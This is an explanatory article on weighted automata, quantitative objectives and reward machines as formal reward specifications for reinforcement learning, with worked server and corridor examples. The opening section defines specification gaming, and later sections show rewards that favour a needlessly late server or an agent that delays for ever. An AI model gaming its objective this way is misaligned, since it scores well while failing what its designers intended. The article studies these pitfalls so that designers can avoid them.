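# Weighted automata and quantitative objectives as formal reward specifications

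## Background: infinite behaviours, automata, environments and strategies

A formal reward specification is an exact mathematical statement of what an artificial agent should maximise. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to write the reward even for a robot in the physical world, since no machine perceives reward by nature. It adds that people usually give the agent the reward as program code, which the agent can query but not inspect.

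A weighted automaton, an alternative to that opaque code, is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of labels and assigns a number to each transition. A rule for combining the numbers then gives each infinite behaviour a single value, so an engineer can work out which behaviour is optimal before training anything. That behaviour may not be what the author wanted. Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective but fails to do what its author intended.

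### Endless behaviour as a sequence of labels

When a sorting program finishes, a tester can compare its output with the right answer. A server does not finish and so has no final output, which means the tester has to judge its whole history.

Two propositions are enough to describe a server that receives requests and gives grants: r, "a request arrives in this step", and g, "the server gives a grant in this step". The label of a step is the set of propositions that hold in it. One possible behaviour begins {r}, {}, {g}, {r, g}, {} and goes on for ever. Automata theorists call such a sequence of labels an infinite word. Its letters come from a finite alphabet, here the four sets {}, {r}, {g} and {r, g}.

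The infinite word is an idealisation, since every real server is eventually switched off, but it is useful because it avoids an arbitrary cut-off. If the history stopped at step one million, whether a request arriving at the last step counted as a failure would depend on that cut-off. Over an infinite word, "every request eventually gets a grant" is either true or false, even though no finite part of the history settles which, because a request that is still unanswered may be granted later.

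A finite automaton can check a condition like this with a fixed amount of memory. It has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and transitions that lead from state to state on a given letter. If every state has exactly one transition for each letter, the automaton is deterministic, and each word produces exactly one sequence of states, called its run. Two states are enough for the server. The automaton starts in *idle* and moves to *waiting* on the label {r}. The other three labels leave it in *idle*, including {r, g}, because the grant answers the request at once. From *waiting*, any label that contains g leads back to *idle*.

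On finite words, an automaton accepts if its run ends in an accepting state. An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance depends on which states the run visits infinitely often. Under the Büchi condition, the run must visit an accepting state infinitely often. With *idle* as the accepting state, the server automaton accepts exactly those words in which every request gets a grant. The coBüchi condition is stricter and requires the run to stay in accepting states from some point on.

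### Conditions with a yes-or-no answer

Drawing an automaton for every requirement is laborious, so engineers often prefer to write a formula. The standard notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) builds LTL formulas from propositions, "or", "not", and two operators about time, "next" and "until". The two most used operators can be defined from these. ◇ ("eventually") means now or at some later step, and □ ("always") means now and at every later step. Combining them gives four basic conditions.

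| In words | In symbols | For the server | What a finite beginning can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually | ◇g | It gives at least one grant | It can confirm the condition, never refute it |
| Always | □g | It gives a grant in every step | It can refute the condition, never confirm it |
| Infinitely often | □◇g | However late it is, another grant is still to come | Nothing |
| Eventually always | ◇□g | From some step on, it gives a grant in every step | Nothing |

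The formulas □◇g and ◇□g are easy to confuse. A server that gives a grant only in every second step satisfies the first but not the second. The formula □(r → ◇g) requires that every request eventually gets a grant.

Some conditions that a finite automaton can check cannot be expressed in LTL. The textbook example is "a grant in every even-numbered step, and anything at all in the odd ones". An automaton only has to remember whether the current step is even or odd, but LTL cannot count in twos. Such conditions belong to the wider omega-regular class, which also contains every condition expressible in LTL. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2010) defines this class as everything that nondeterministic Büchi automata can recognise. "Nondeterministic" means that a state may have several transitions for the same letter, and that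 the automaton accepts a word if at least one of its runs is accepting.

An omega-regular condition is a function that returns 1 for the words that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. The condition □(r → ◇g) therefore gives 1 both to a server that answers within a millisecond and to one that takes a week. To capture such differences, Chatterjee and colleagues generalise the function so that it returns a real number, which could represent the peak power a system draws, its average response time, or its long-run rate of failure. A quantitative objective is a function of this kind that an agent is to maximise.

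### Environments, policies and games

An agent chooses actions, and the infinite word that results depends on both those actions and the environment. The usual model of this interaction is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A labelling function specifies the propositions that hold in each state, turning a run s₀a₀s₁a₁… of the MDP into an infinite word that an automaton can read.

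A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Alur and colleagues use the most general form, which takes the entire run so far and returns a probability for each action. A policy that looks only at the current state is called memoryless, or positional. Once the policy is fixed, the probability of any finite beginning of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions taken and the environment's probabilities for the moves that followed. These products determine a single probability distribution over infinite runs. The value of a policy under a yes-or-no condition is the probability that the run satisfies the condition.

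When the probabilities are unknown, or the designer does not want to rely on them, an opponent can take the place of chance. A two-player game on a graph has a finite set of vertices, each belonging to one of the players, and a token that moves along the edges for ever. The player who owns the token's current vertex chooses the next edge. In the server example, one player decides when requests arrive and the other decides when to give grants. In game theory, a player's policy is called a strategy. Software designers use such games, and Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018) explain in *Graph games and reactive synthesis* how constructing a correct program from an LTL formula reduces to finding a winning strategy in such a game.

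How much a strategy has to remember is a recurring question. Suppose a robot in a corridor between rooms A and B must visit both rooms infinitely often (□◇a ∧ □◇b). A deterministic memoryless strategy sends it the same way every time it is in the middle of the corridor, so it visits at most one of the rooms infinitely often. One bit of memory, recording which room to visit next, is enough to solve the problem. A strategy that uses a fixed finite number of such memory states is called a finite-memory strategy. If the robot instead tosses a coin each time it is in the middle, it visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1, but this isn't guaranteed, because the coin could land heads every time.

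That reservation separates two ways of scoring a strategy. Its expected value is the average of the objective over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. Its guaranteed, or worst-case, value is the lowest score that any behaviour of the opponent can force. A small MDP in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two can differ widely. The agent starts in s₀ and must eventually reach s₁. Action a₁ leads to s₁ or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to s₁ with some small probability ε at each step and otherwise stays. The first action succeeds with probability 0.5. The second succeeds with probability 1, because the chance of still waiting after n steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shrinks to zero as n grows.

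If an opponent decides the random moves instead, it picks the dead end after a₁ and keeps the agent waiting for ever after a₂. Both actions then have a guaranteed value of 0, even though their expected values differ greatly. Expected value suits an environment whose moves are truly random and not chosen to work against the agent, while guaranteed value suits one that may be hostile or for which the designer has no statistics. Optimising the guaranteed value often lowers average performance considerably.

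### The usual reward, and a task it cannot express

Reinforcement learning usually works with expected values and an objective much simpler than an automaton. The designer assigns a number r(s, a, s′) to each transition of the MDP and picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises the expected value of the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. In the four-state example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in s₁, and γ is 0.9. Action a₁ then gives a discounted sum of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 in half of all runs and 0 in the other half, so its expected value is 4.5.

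The agent usually has to find a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities. It has a simulator, or the real system, which it can restart and in which it can take an action and observe the next state. This is enough for discounted sums. As Jothimurugan and colleagues recount, learning algorithms can, with high confidence, come close to the optimal policy after a finite number of samples. The discounted sum is popular in large part because of such guarantees.

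A reward function that assigns a number to each transition is limited because that number cannot depend on what happened earlier. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the task of going from a state s to a state t and then back to s. If s and t are the left and right ends of a corridor with a few cells in between, a step to the right from a given cell is progress on the way out but a mistake on the way back, and the reward function has to give both the same number.

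Whatever rewards the designer chooses, some optimal policy fails the task. With this form of reward, an MDP always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic. In the corridor, such a policy cannot make the round trip, because if it moves right through the middle cells to reach t, it will move right again when it enters them on the way back. The agent needs one bit of memory to record whether it is "outbound" or "returning", and a finite automaton is a natural place to keep it.

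### Where the ideas come from

Numeric payoffs in games without a fixed end go back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). He studied games in which two players with opposed interests move simultaneously and play has some chance of ending at every step. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Stochastic game*, every such game has a value, and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. The chance of ending acts as a discount factor: if play continues with probability γ after each step, a payoff t steps ahead is received with probability γᵗ. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski introduced the undiscounted counterpart in *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games* (1979). In their game, two players take turns moving a pawn along the edges of a finite graph with a number on each edge. One tries to raise the long-run average of the numbers and the other to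 lower it. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved that each player can secure the game's value with a memoryless strategy. Their proof uses a finite game that stops when a position recurs with the same player to move, and whose payoff is the average over the loop just completed. Graph games also had roots in automata theory and logic, and *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) traces how they then became important for verifying programs and constructing them automatically.

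In 2008 Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger applied these payoffs to words instead of games. Weighted automata already existed, but the older theory required the operations on weights to form an algebraic structure called a semiring, which limit averages and discounted sums do not fit. The three researchers dropped that requirement, defined the value by a function on whole sequences of weights, and called the result quantitative languages. Ten years later, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) developed a closely related idea for reinforcement learning in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They had a different aim, which was to let the agent see the structure of its reward so that it could learn faster. Their reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of the environment and emits a reward at each step.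 One of their examples gives a reward of 1 when the agent brings coffee to an office without having stepped on any of the decorations in its way, and another does so when the agent has patrolled four locations in a set order. Both rewards depend on history. The agent takes into account the current states of both the machine and the environment, and given both states, the reward no longer depends on earlier history. Alur and colleagues later brought the two lines of work much closer by defining the value of a reward machine over an infinite run, either as a discounted sum or as a limit average.

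## Writing the reward as an automaton with weights

### The definition

The server automaton with the states *idle* and *waiting* can only accept or reject a word. To turn it into a reward, the designer puts a number on each transition. Chatterjee and colleagues define a weighted automaton as a finite automaton with states Q, initial state q₀, alphabet Σ, and at least one transition (q, σ, q′) for every state q and letter σ. Instead of accepting states, it has a weight function that gives each transition a rational number.

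A run on an infinite word now produces an infinite sequence of weights v₀v₁v₂…. An aggregator Val, such as the long-run average or the discounted sum, turns that sequence into one number. The value of a word w is the supremum over its runs, meaning the smallest number that no run exceeds:

L(w) = sup { Val(v₀v₁v₂…) : v₀v₁v₂… are the weights of some run on w }

In a deterministic automaton each word has only one run, and the supremum is simply the value of that run.

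Nondeterminism lets an automaton guess. Suppose a server gives a grant to one of two clients in every step, and the designer wants to score the server by the share of grants that the better-served client gets. A nondeterministic limit-average automaton can guess at the start which client to count and put weight 1 on each grant to that client. The supremum over its runs is then the better-served client's share.

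No deterministic limit-average automaton can do this. If client 1 gets every grant from some point on, the value has to be 1, so the automaton must soon enter a cycle whose average weight is 1. The same holds for client 2. If the server instead alternates between n grants to client 1 and n grants to client 2, the right value is 1/2, but for large n the automaton spends nearly all its time in such cycles and its average comes close to 1.

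An agent in training needs a numerical reward after each step, and a nondeterministic automaton cannot always provide one. In the example, a grant to client 1 has weight 1 or 0 depending on which client does better in the long run, which nobody knows when the grant is made. Designers therefore normally write the reward as a deterministic automaton.

### Two meanings of the name

Marcel-Paul Schützenberger introduced weighted automata in 1961. In the theory that grew from his work, the two operations of a semiring determine the value of a word: ⊗ combines the weights along a run, and ⊕ combines the results of all accepting runs. If ⊗ and ⊕ are ordinary multiplication and addition, and every transition has weight 1, the value of a finite word is the number of its accepting runs. If ⊗ is addition and ⊕ is maximum, the value is the largest total weight of any accepting run.

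Boker, in *Quantitative vs. Weighted Automata*, calls this the algebraic view and contrasts it with the quantitative view, which the definition above follows. Two transitions on the same letter always represent a choice in the quantitative view, where the supremum takes the better one, whereas their meaning in the algebraic view depends on ⊕. Neither family contains the other, because counting runs cannot be interpreted as a choice and the limit average lacks the distributivity over maximum that a semiring requires. Later algebraic work dropped the distributivity requirement, which admitted aggregators like the limit average, but it still has no general counterpart to an opponent's choice. The quantitative view represents that choice with the infimum, so it carries over directly to two-player games.

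A reward ranks behaviours from worse to better, so it fits the quantitative view of these automata, not the algebraic one. Boker prefers to reserve the name "weighted automata" for the algebraic family and call the other family "quantitative automata", but much of the literature, including Chatterjee and colleagues, uses "weighted automata" for the quantitative family.

### From a task to a machine

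The designer starts by choosing propositions to label each step of the environment. The automaton can reward only what these labels record. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues use a grid world modelled on Minecraft, with propositions such as "got wood" and "used factory". Their labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions that hold in it. Because L takes the action and both states as input, a label can record an event, such as a movement, as well as a situation.

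The next decision is how much history to remember. Two histories can share a state if every continuation should earn the same weights after both. Three of the tasks that Camacho and colleagues list need different amounts of memory:

- "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" needs a single state when the designer charges for each night-time step outside, because the current label settles whether to charge.
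- "Always avoid zombies" also needs one state if each step near a zombie has its own cost. If a single encounter should forfeit all later reward, the automaton needs another state to record that it happened.
- Collecting wood and iron in any order and then using the factory needs five states: nothing yet, wood only, iron only, both, and done.

The last step is to assign the weights. For the wood-and-iron task, a weight of 1 on the transition from "both" to "done", and 0 on every other transition, rewards completion once. A designer who prefers to write formulas can have a program build the automaton. Camacho and colleagues translate several languages, including versions of LTL and regular expressions, into finite automata and then add rewards to the transitions. For the LTL variants they discuss, the automaton can be large, and the translation can take time doubly exponential in the length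 of the formula.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the result a reward machine. In the general definition of Camacho and colleagues, each transition outputs a reward function of s, a and s′. When these functions are all constant, the machine is a deterministic weighted automaton, and the learning algorithm determines how the weights are aggregated, usually by a discounted sum.

To use the machine, the agent runs it beside the environment. Formally this gives a new MDP, the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Write δ(q, σ) for the state that the automaton enters from q on the letter σ. In the product, action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability

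- P(s, a, s′), if q′ = δ(q, L(s, a, s′));
- 0, otherwise.

The reward for this step is the weight of the automaton's transition from q to q′ on that label. It depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so the standard algorithms for MDPs apply.

For the round trip in a corridor of five cells, an automaton with the states *outbound*, *returning* and *done* gives a product with 15 pairs of cell and automaton state. A memoryless policy on these pairs can go right from the middle cell when the automaton is in *outbound* and left when it is in *returning*, which no memoryless policy on the five cells alone could do. The drawback is that the state space grows by a factor equal to the number of automaton states.

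### A server that should be neither slow nor wasteful

*Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) gives a worked example in which several clients share a resource. The specification requires that every request eventually gets a grant and that no two clients get one at the same time. A server that gives grants to the clients in turn, whether or not they asked, satisfies this specification, as does one that makes every client wait a very long time.

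The designer could rule out such servers by adding more yes-or-no conditions. Bloem and colleagues object that these conditions are easy to forget and hard to get right, and that they often make the specification impossible for any server to satisfy. Another problem is that a fixed deadline depends on the number of clients and the length of a step. Bloem and colleagues prefer to keep the short specification and use weights to rank the servers that meet it.

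Their smallest example has one client, and the server must give a grant in the same step as the request or in the next one. Three servers meet this condition. The *constant* server gives a grant in every step, the *prompt* server gives one exactly when a request arrives, and the *late* server waits one step whenever it can. Bloem and colleagues consider three charges, one for every grant, one for unneeded grants only, and one for delay. The two-state automaton can carry all three, with weight 1 for a good step and 0 for a charged one:

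| From | Label | To | Charge for every grant | Charge for unneeded grants | Charge for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | {} | idle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| idle | {r} | waiting | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| idle | {g} | idle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| idle | {r, g} | idle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| waiting | {} or {r} | waiting | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| waiting | {g} or {r, g} | idle | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The value of a behaviour is the limit average of its weights, so a behaviour that is never penalized has value 1. For the word that repeats {r}, {g}, {g}, penalizing every grant gives 1/3, because two steps in three contain a grant. Penalizing only unneeded grants gives 2/3, because only the second grant in each round answers no request. Penalizing delay also gives 2/3.

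Bloem and colleagues score a server by its guaranteed value, the lowest over all patterns of requests:

| Server | Charge for every grant | Charge for unneeded grants | Charge for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

A designer who wants to avoid waste might well charge for every grant, but this ranks the late server highest of the three. When a request arrives in every step, that server grants only every second step, answering two requests at once. Charging only for unneeded grants removes the incentive to delay, but gives the prompt and late servers the same value. Adding the charges for unneeded grants and for delay gives the prompt server a guaranteed value of 2, the late server 1.5 and the constant server 1. Adding the charges for unneeded grants and for every grant ranks the late server first again, with 1.5 against 1 for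 the prompt server.

#### Weights in order of priority

With two clients and at most one grant per step, the server cannot always answer both immediately. Suppose both send a request in every second step. If the server answers client 1 immediately and client 2 one step later, the delay penalties give client 1 a value of 1 and client 2 a value of 1/2. Reversing the order swaps these values but leaves their sum at 1.5, so a reward that adds them does not distinguish between the two orders.

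Bloem and colleagues express a priority by giving each transition a vector of weights, here with one component per client. They average the vectors and compare the results lexicographically, so the vector with the higher first component ranks higher, and the second component matters only when the first components are equal. Serving client 1 first gives ⟨1, 1/2⟩, which ranks above ⟨1/2, 1⟩. When the averages do not converge, Bloem and colleagues take the limit inferior of the whole vectors. For a sequence that alternates between ⟨1, 1⟩ and ⟨2, 0⟩, this is ⟨1, 1⟩, whereas taking the limit inferior of each component separately would give ⟨1, 0⟩.

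A single number can replace the vector if the first weight is multiplied by a large enough factor. With whole-number weights, the averages of two cycles in a game with n positions are either equal or differ by at least 1/n². Bloem and colleagues therefore use the combined weight m·r₁ + r₂, where m is n² times the largest value of r₂, plus 1. Any gain in the first average then outweighs anything the second could contribute. An arbitrary factor such as 10 doesn't guarantee this. In a game with 1,000 positions and second weights of at most 1, m is 1,000,001.

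#### Constructing the best server

To rank servers that miss the deadline below all those that meet it, Bloem and colleagues combine the weighted automaton with one that checks the deadline. The combined automaton adds 1 to every weight, but after a missed deadline it moves to a state where every later weight is 0. A behaviour that misses the deadline therefore gets value 0, and every other behaviour gets a value between 1 and 2.

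Each transition then becomes two moves in a game. The client decides whether to send a request, and the server decides whether to give a grant. An optimal strategy for the server is a program for it. For the one-client example with the penalty for unneeded grants, the method produces a server of value 2, the highest possible. Bloem and colleagues prove that an optimal finite-state server exists for any automaton with lexicographic limit averages, and they give an algorithm that constructs it. Their result also covers automata that incorporate a safety condition, which is a condition whose violation can always be detected after finitely many steps.

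An optimal finite-state server may not exist when the condition is "every request eventually gets a grant". If every grant is penalized, a server that gives one every k steps scores 1 − 1/k, so a larger k is always better and no finite-state server reaches 1. The algorithm can still construct a server as close to the optimum as the designer asks, but a near-optimal server hardly ever gives a grant. Bloem and colleagues conclude that the designer should penalize unneeded grants instead. Their evidence consists of proofs and small examples like these, without measurements on a larger system.

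### Building a reward from parts

Large specifications are easier to write in pieces. Chatterjee and colleagues study four ways of combining objectives L₁ and L₂: the maximum, the minimum, the sum, and the complement 1 − L₁, which reverses a ranking. A class of automata is closed under an operation if the result always has an automaton in the same class. For infinite words they find:

| Aggregator | Automata | Maximum | Minimum | Complement | Sum |
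|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | either kind | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Smallest weight that recurs for ever | either kind | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Largest weight that recurs for ever | deterministic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Largest weight that recurs for ever | nondeterministic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit average | deterministic | no | no | no | no |
| Limit average | nondeterministic | yes | no | no | no |
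| Discounted sum | deterministic | no | no | yes | yes |
| Discounted sum | nondeterministic | yes | no | no | yes |

The rows that matter most for an agent's reward are those for deterministic limit-average automata, which are closed under none of the four operations, and deterministic discounted-sum automata, which are closed only under complement and sum.

A designer can add two discounted-sum rewards with the same discount factor by running both automata side by side and adding their weights at each step. Chatterjee and colleagues use the example of 100 dollars split equally between two banks. One bank pays 8% in good times and 2% in bad times, and the other pays 6% and 4%. The automaton for the split investment tracks the state of both banks and outputs the sum of the two halved rewards, which is 7 dollars per step when both are in a good state.

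With limit averages, adding two automata's weights step by step can give a different objective from adding their values. For example, over words in the letters a and b, one automaton can give weight 1 to each a and 0 to each b, while the other does the reverse. The weights then add up to 1 at every step, so their average is 1. In a word with blocks of doubling length (one a, two b's, four a's, eight b's, and so on), the share of each letter keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The limit average is defined by the limit inferior, so each automaton gives this word the value 1/3, and the two values add up to 2/3.

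No other deterministic limit-average automaton can fix this. The two shares add up to 1 on every word that ends in a repeating pattern, so every cycle the automaton can reach must have average weight 1. Long runs consist almost entirely of cycles, so the automaton gives 1 to every word, including the one that should get 2/3.

This difference rarely matters for an agent in a finite MDP. Under a finite-memory policy, the long-run averages converge with probability 1, so the two ways of adding give the same result. The difference can matter in a game, where an opponent with unlimited memory can prevent the averages from converging.

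Adding the scores of two clients also fixes the trade-off between them, so good service to one can make up for bad service to the other. A designer who wants to protect the worse-served client needs the minimum of the two scores, but the table shows that neither limit-average nor discounted-sum automata are closed under minimum, even with nondeterminism. The designer then has to keep the two objectives separate, for example as components of a vector, and let the algorithm that computes the policy combine them.

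### Replacing the hand-written labels

All of this assumes the labels are available, but someone has to program the labelling function for each environment. Three methods from 2026 reduce that work or extend what the machine can express.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, label transitions with conditions on the raw environment state. A transition fires when the robot's coordinates satisfy, say, 2 ≤ x < 3, rather than when the environment emits the label "in the left office". In each machine state, every input must satisfy the condition of at least one outgoing transition, and to keep the machine deterministic, no input may satisfy the conditions of two transitions that lead to different states. Turning each condition into a label would give an ordinary reward machine, so the advantage is convenience, since the agent can learn in a standard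 environment that emits no labels.

Krug and Neider tested their method on a 15-by-11 office grid, a continuous version of it, and a modified Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One office task gives rewards of 1 and 2 for visiting two rooms in order, and 10 for then returning to the start. With the same random seeds, the method performed exactly like the corresponding method for reward machines, and it reached the optimum on the grid. Another version, which infers the machine from observed rewards, recovered an equivalent machine on the grid. In the continuous office, when it had to find the numerical bounds itself, it placed a boundary at 4.99995 instead of 5, so the inferred reward was wrong in a very thin strip.

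Real-time deadlines need more than extra conditions. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical inequalities and time limits, can express "whenever the arm reaches a target, it returns to the centre within 30 time units". *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates such formulas into automata with a clock. Each new deadline can start another copy of the automaton, so the machine stores a list of clock readings with the possible automaton states for each. This goes beyond a finite-state machine, and the experiments cap the list at 50 entries. Where the automaton is nondeterministic, the agent chooses by taking an extra action. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

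The tests used five simulated control environments, from a pole balanced on a cart to a robotic hand. The agent had to reach one region and then another while staying within safe limits, and in the harder version it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Agents with the machine quickly learned to satisfy the formula every time without the deadline, and did so always or nearly always with it. The comparison agents, which had a record of past observations or a recurrent neural network in place of the machine, succeeded far less often when the deadline was added. They also received a different reward, a score for how strongly the behaviour satisfied the formula, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the machine's memory from that of its reward.

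*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sentence such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle". A large language model generates the propositions and the machine, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, decides which propositions hold in each image. Because these labels can be wrong, the agent tracks the probability that the machine is in each state.

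Parac and colleagues tested the language step on 12 tasks with ten runs each. In 114 of the 120 runs, the language model's machine was equivalent to an expert's, and the other six machines were malformed. When the language model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were equivalent. Agents that learned from the image labels succeeded in 95 to 100% of attempts on a simple grid, 53 to 98% in robotic manipulation, and 56 to 93% when collecting objects in a 3D world. Methods without a reward machine never exceeded 73% on any task. For this training, however, they used the expert's propositions and machines, so the success rates measure the image labels and not the performance of an agent trained on a machine that the language model wrote.

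## Choosing how weights are combined over an endless run

Changing the aggregator can change which behaviour is optimal, even if every weight stays the same. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* with three paths through a small environment. The preferred path depends on whether the designer takes the sum, the mean or the maximum of the rewards. They suggest changing the aggregator rather than the rewards when the rewards already mean something in the task, as portfolio returns do.

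### Six aggregators

For a sequence of weights v₀v₁v₂…, the common aggregators are:

| Aggregator | Formula | Example of use | Yes-or-no condition it generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infimum | inf {vₙ : n ≥ 0} | The bottleneck on a network route | Always (□) |
| Supremum | sup {vₙ : n ≥ 0} | Peak power | Eventually (◇) |
| Limit inferior | lim (n→∞) inf {vᵢ : i ≥ n} | A service level that the system eventually never falls below | Eventually always (◇□), or coBüchi |
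| Limit superior | lim (n→∞) sup {vᵢ : i ≥ n} | Peak power after the start-up phase | Infinitely often (□◇), or Büchi |
| Limit average | lim inf (n→∞) (v₀ + … + vₙ₋₁)/n | Long-run rate of failure | None |
| Discounted sum | v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + … | Failures, when later ones matter less | None |

An automaton has finitely many weights, so the supremum is the largest weight that occurs in a run, and the limit superior is the largest that occurs infinitely often. The infimum and limit inferior are the corresponding smallest weights. If all weights are 0 or 1, these four aggregators reduce to the conditions in the last column. For example, the infimum is 1 exactly when every step has weight 1.

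Chatterjee and colleagues show that, under the limit average and the discounted sum, the behaviours scoring at least some threshold need not form an omega-regular condition, even when the automaton is deterministic. They also show that any limit-average automaton with weights between 0 and 1 has an equivalent that uses only 0 and 1, so its value can be read as a share of good steps. Not every discounted-sum automaton has such an equivalent.

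A designer wants to keep power and failures low. Negating the weights turns these quantities into rewards, so the designer maximises an infimum instead of minimising peak power.

### Three schedules

Suppose a machine must commit at the start to one of three schedules of weights:

- Quick gives 6, then 1 for ever.
- Steady gives 0, 0, then 3 for ever.
- Bursty gives 0, 0, 0, 8 and repeats this for ever.

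| Aggregator | Quick | Steady | Bursty | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | Quick |
| Supremum | 6 | 3 | 8 | Bursty |
| Limit inferior | 1 | 3 | 0 | Steady |
| Limit superior | 1 | 3 | 8 | Bursty |
| Limit average | 1 | 3 | 2 | Steady |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 15 | 24.3 | 17.0 | Steady |

Each schedule is best under at least one aggregator. The best schedule under the discounted sum also depends on γ, and with γ = 0.5 it would be Quick.

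The right ranking depends on what the weights measure. If they measure a patient's oxygen supply, the infimum is appropriate, because the two zeros at the start make Steady unacceptable. If they measure the quality of candidate drugs, the maximum is appropriate, because only the best candidate matters. Tang and colleagues list drug discovery among the uses of a maximum. For a factory's daily profit, a long-run average or a discounted sum makes more sense.

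### One good moment or one bad one

Under the supremum, a single high weight is enough to give a run a high value. Once Bursty has reached its first 8, it could give 0 for ever and still score 8. The infimum has the opposite problem, since no later weight can raise Steady's value after its first 0. If 0 is also the lowest weight available, no later weight can lower the value either, so the agent has no reason to prefer one continuation to another.

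The supremum also does not depend on when the largest weight occurs. Tang and colleagues use a discounted maximum, max {v₀, γv₁, γ²v₂, …}, in which later weights count for less. With γ = 0.9, Bursty's first 8 comes after three steps and counts for 5.83, so Quick's immediate 6 now ranks first.

These differences affect what an observer can learn from a finite part of the run. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that watches the run and rules out values that are no longer possible. For an infimum, the monitor can reject a false claim that the value is at least v as soon as a weight below v appears. For a supremum, it can reject a false claim that the value is at most v as soon as a weight above v appears. For a discounted sum, it can eventually reject false claims of both kinds, because later steps contribute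 less and less. With γ = 0.9 and weights between 0 and 8, everything after the first 50 steps adds at most about 0.41. For a limit average whose later weights are unconstrained, no finite beginning of the run rules out any value.

### What a limit average ignores

An aggregator is prefix-independent if adding or removing any finite prefix of the run leaves the value unchanged. The limit inferior, limit superior and limit average all have this property, which is convenient when only long-run behavior matters.

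The drawback is that a finite stretch of harm, however long, does not change the limit average. If a million steps of weight −1,000 come before Steady, the limit average is still 3. Even harm that continues forever has no effect if it becomes rare enough. Suppose the weight is −1,000 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 3 at all others. At most √n of the first n steps are harmful, a share that shrinks to zero as n grows, so the limit average is again 3.

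Good outcomes can also be delayed without lowering a run's value. Steady would have the same value if it began with two million zeros instead of two. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows that this can lead an agent to delay forever. In its example, an agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action. If it does so in cycle k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent that lives for m cycles does best to wait until the last one. As m grows, the optimal agent waits longer, and in the limit it never acts and receives nothing.

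For runs that end in a repeating loop, *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) gives an example of an objective that penalizes delay by subtracting the number of steps before the loop from the loop's average weight. The loops in that example have averages such as 60 and 70, so a delay of two steps matters little. For the three schedules, the same rule gives Quick 1 − 1 = 0, Steady 3 − 2 = 1 and Bursty 2 − 0 = 2, which moves Bursty ahead of Steady. The designer therefore has to scale the penalty to the weights. The rule also counts only the number of steps before the loop, not how harmful they were.

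Prefix independence applies to the sequence of weights, so early behaviour can still affect the value if the automaton remembers it and changes all later weights. The server automaton does this by giving weight 0 for ever after a missed deadline. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) contains a game with the same feature, in which both players get 1 if they reach a vertex where every further step has reward 1, and 0 otherwise, whatever the rewards along the way. This kind of memory suits harm that should never be forgiven, but it is poorly suited to anything less serious because the agent loses all incentive after one mistake.

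### When the averages do not converge

The ordinary long-run average exists only if the averages over longer and longer prefixes converge. They do not converge for the word made of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, an example Hutter also uses. Each block is one step longer than everything before it, so the average is above 1/2 at the end of every block of 1s and below 1/2 at the end of every block of 0s.

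The limit inferior gives this sequence 1/3, as before, but the limit superior gives it 2/3. The two versions agree for any sequence that ends in a repeating pattern, as the three schedules do.

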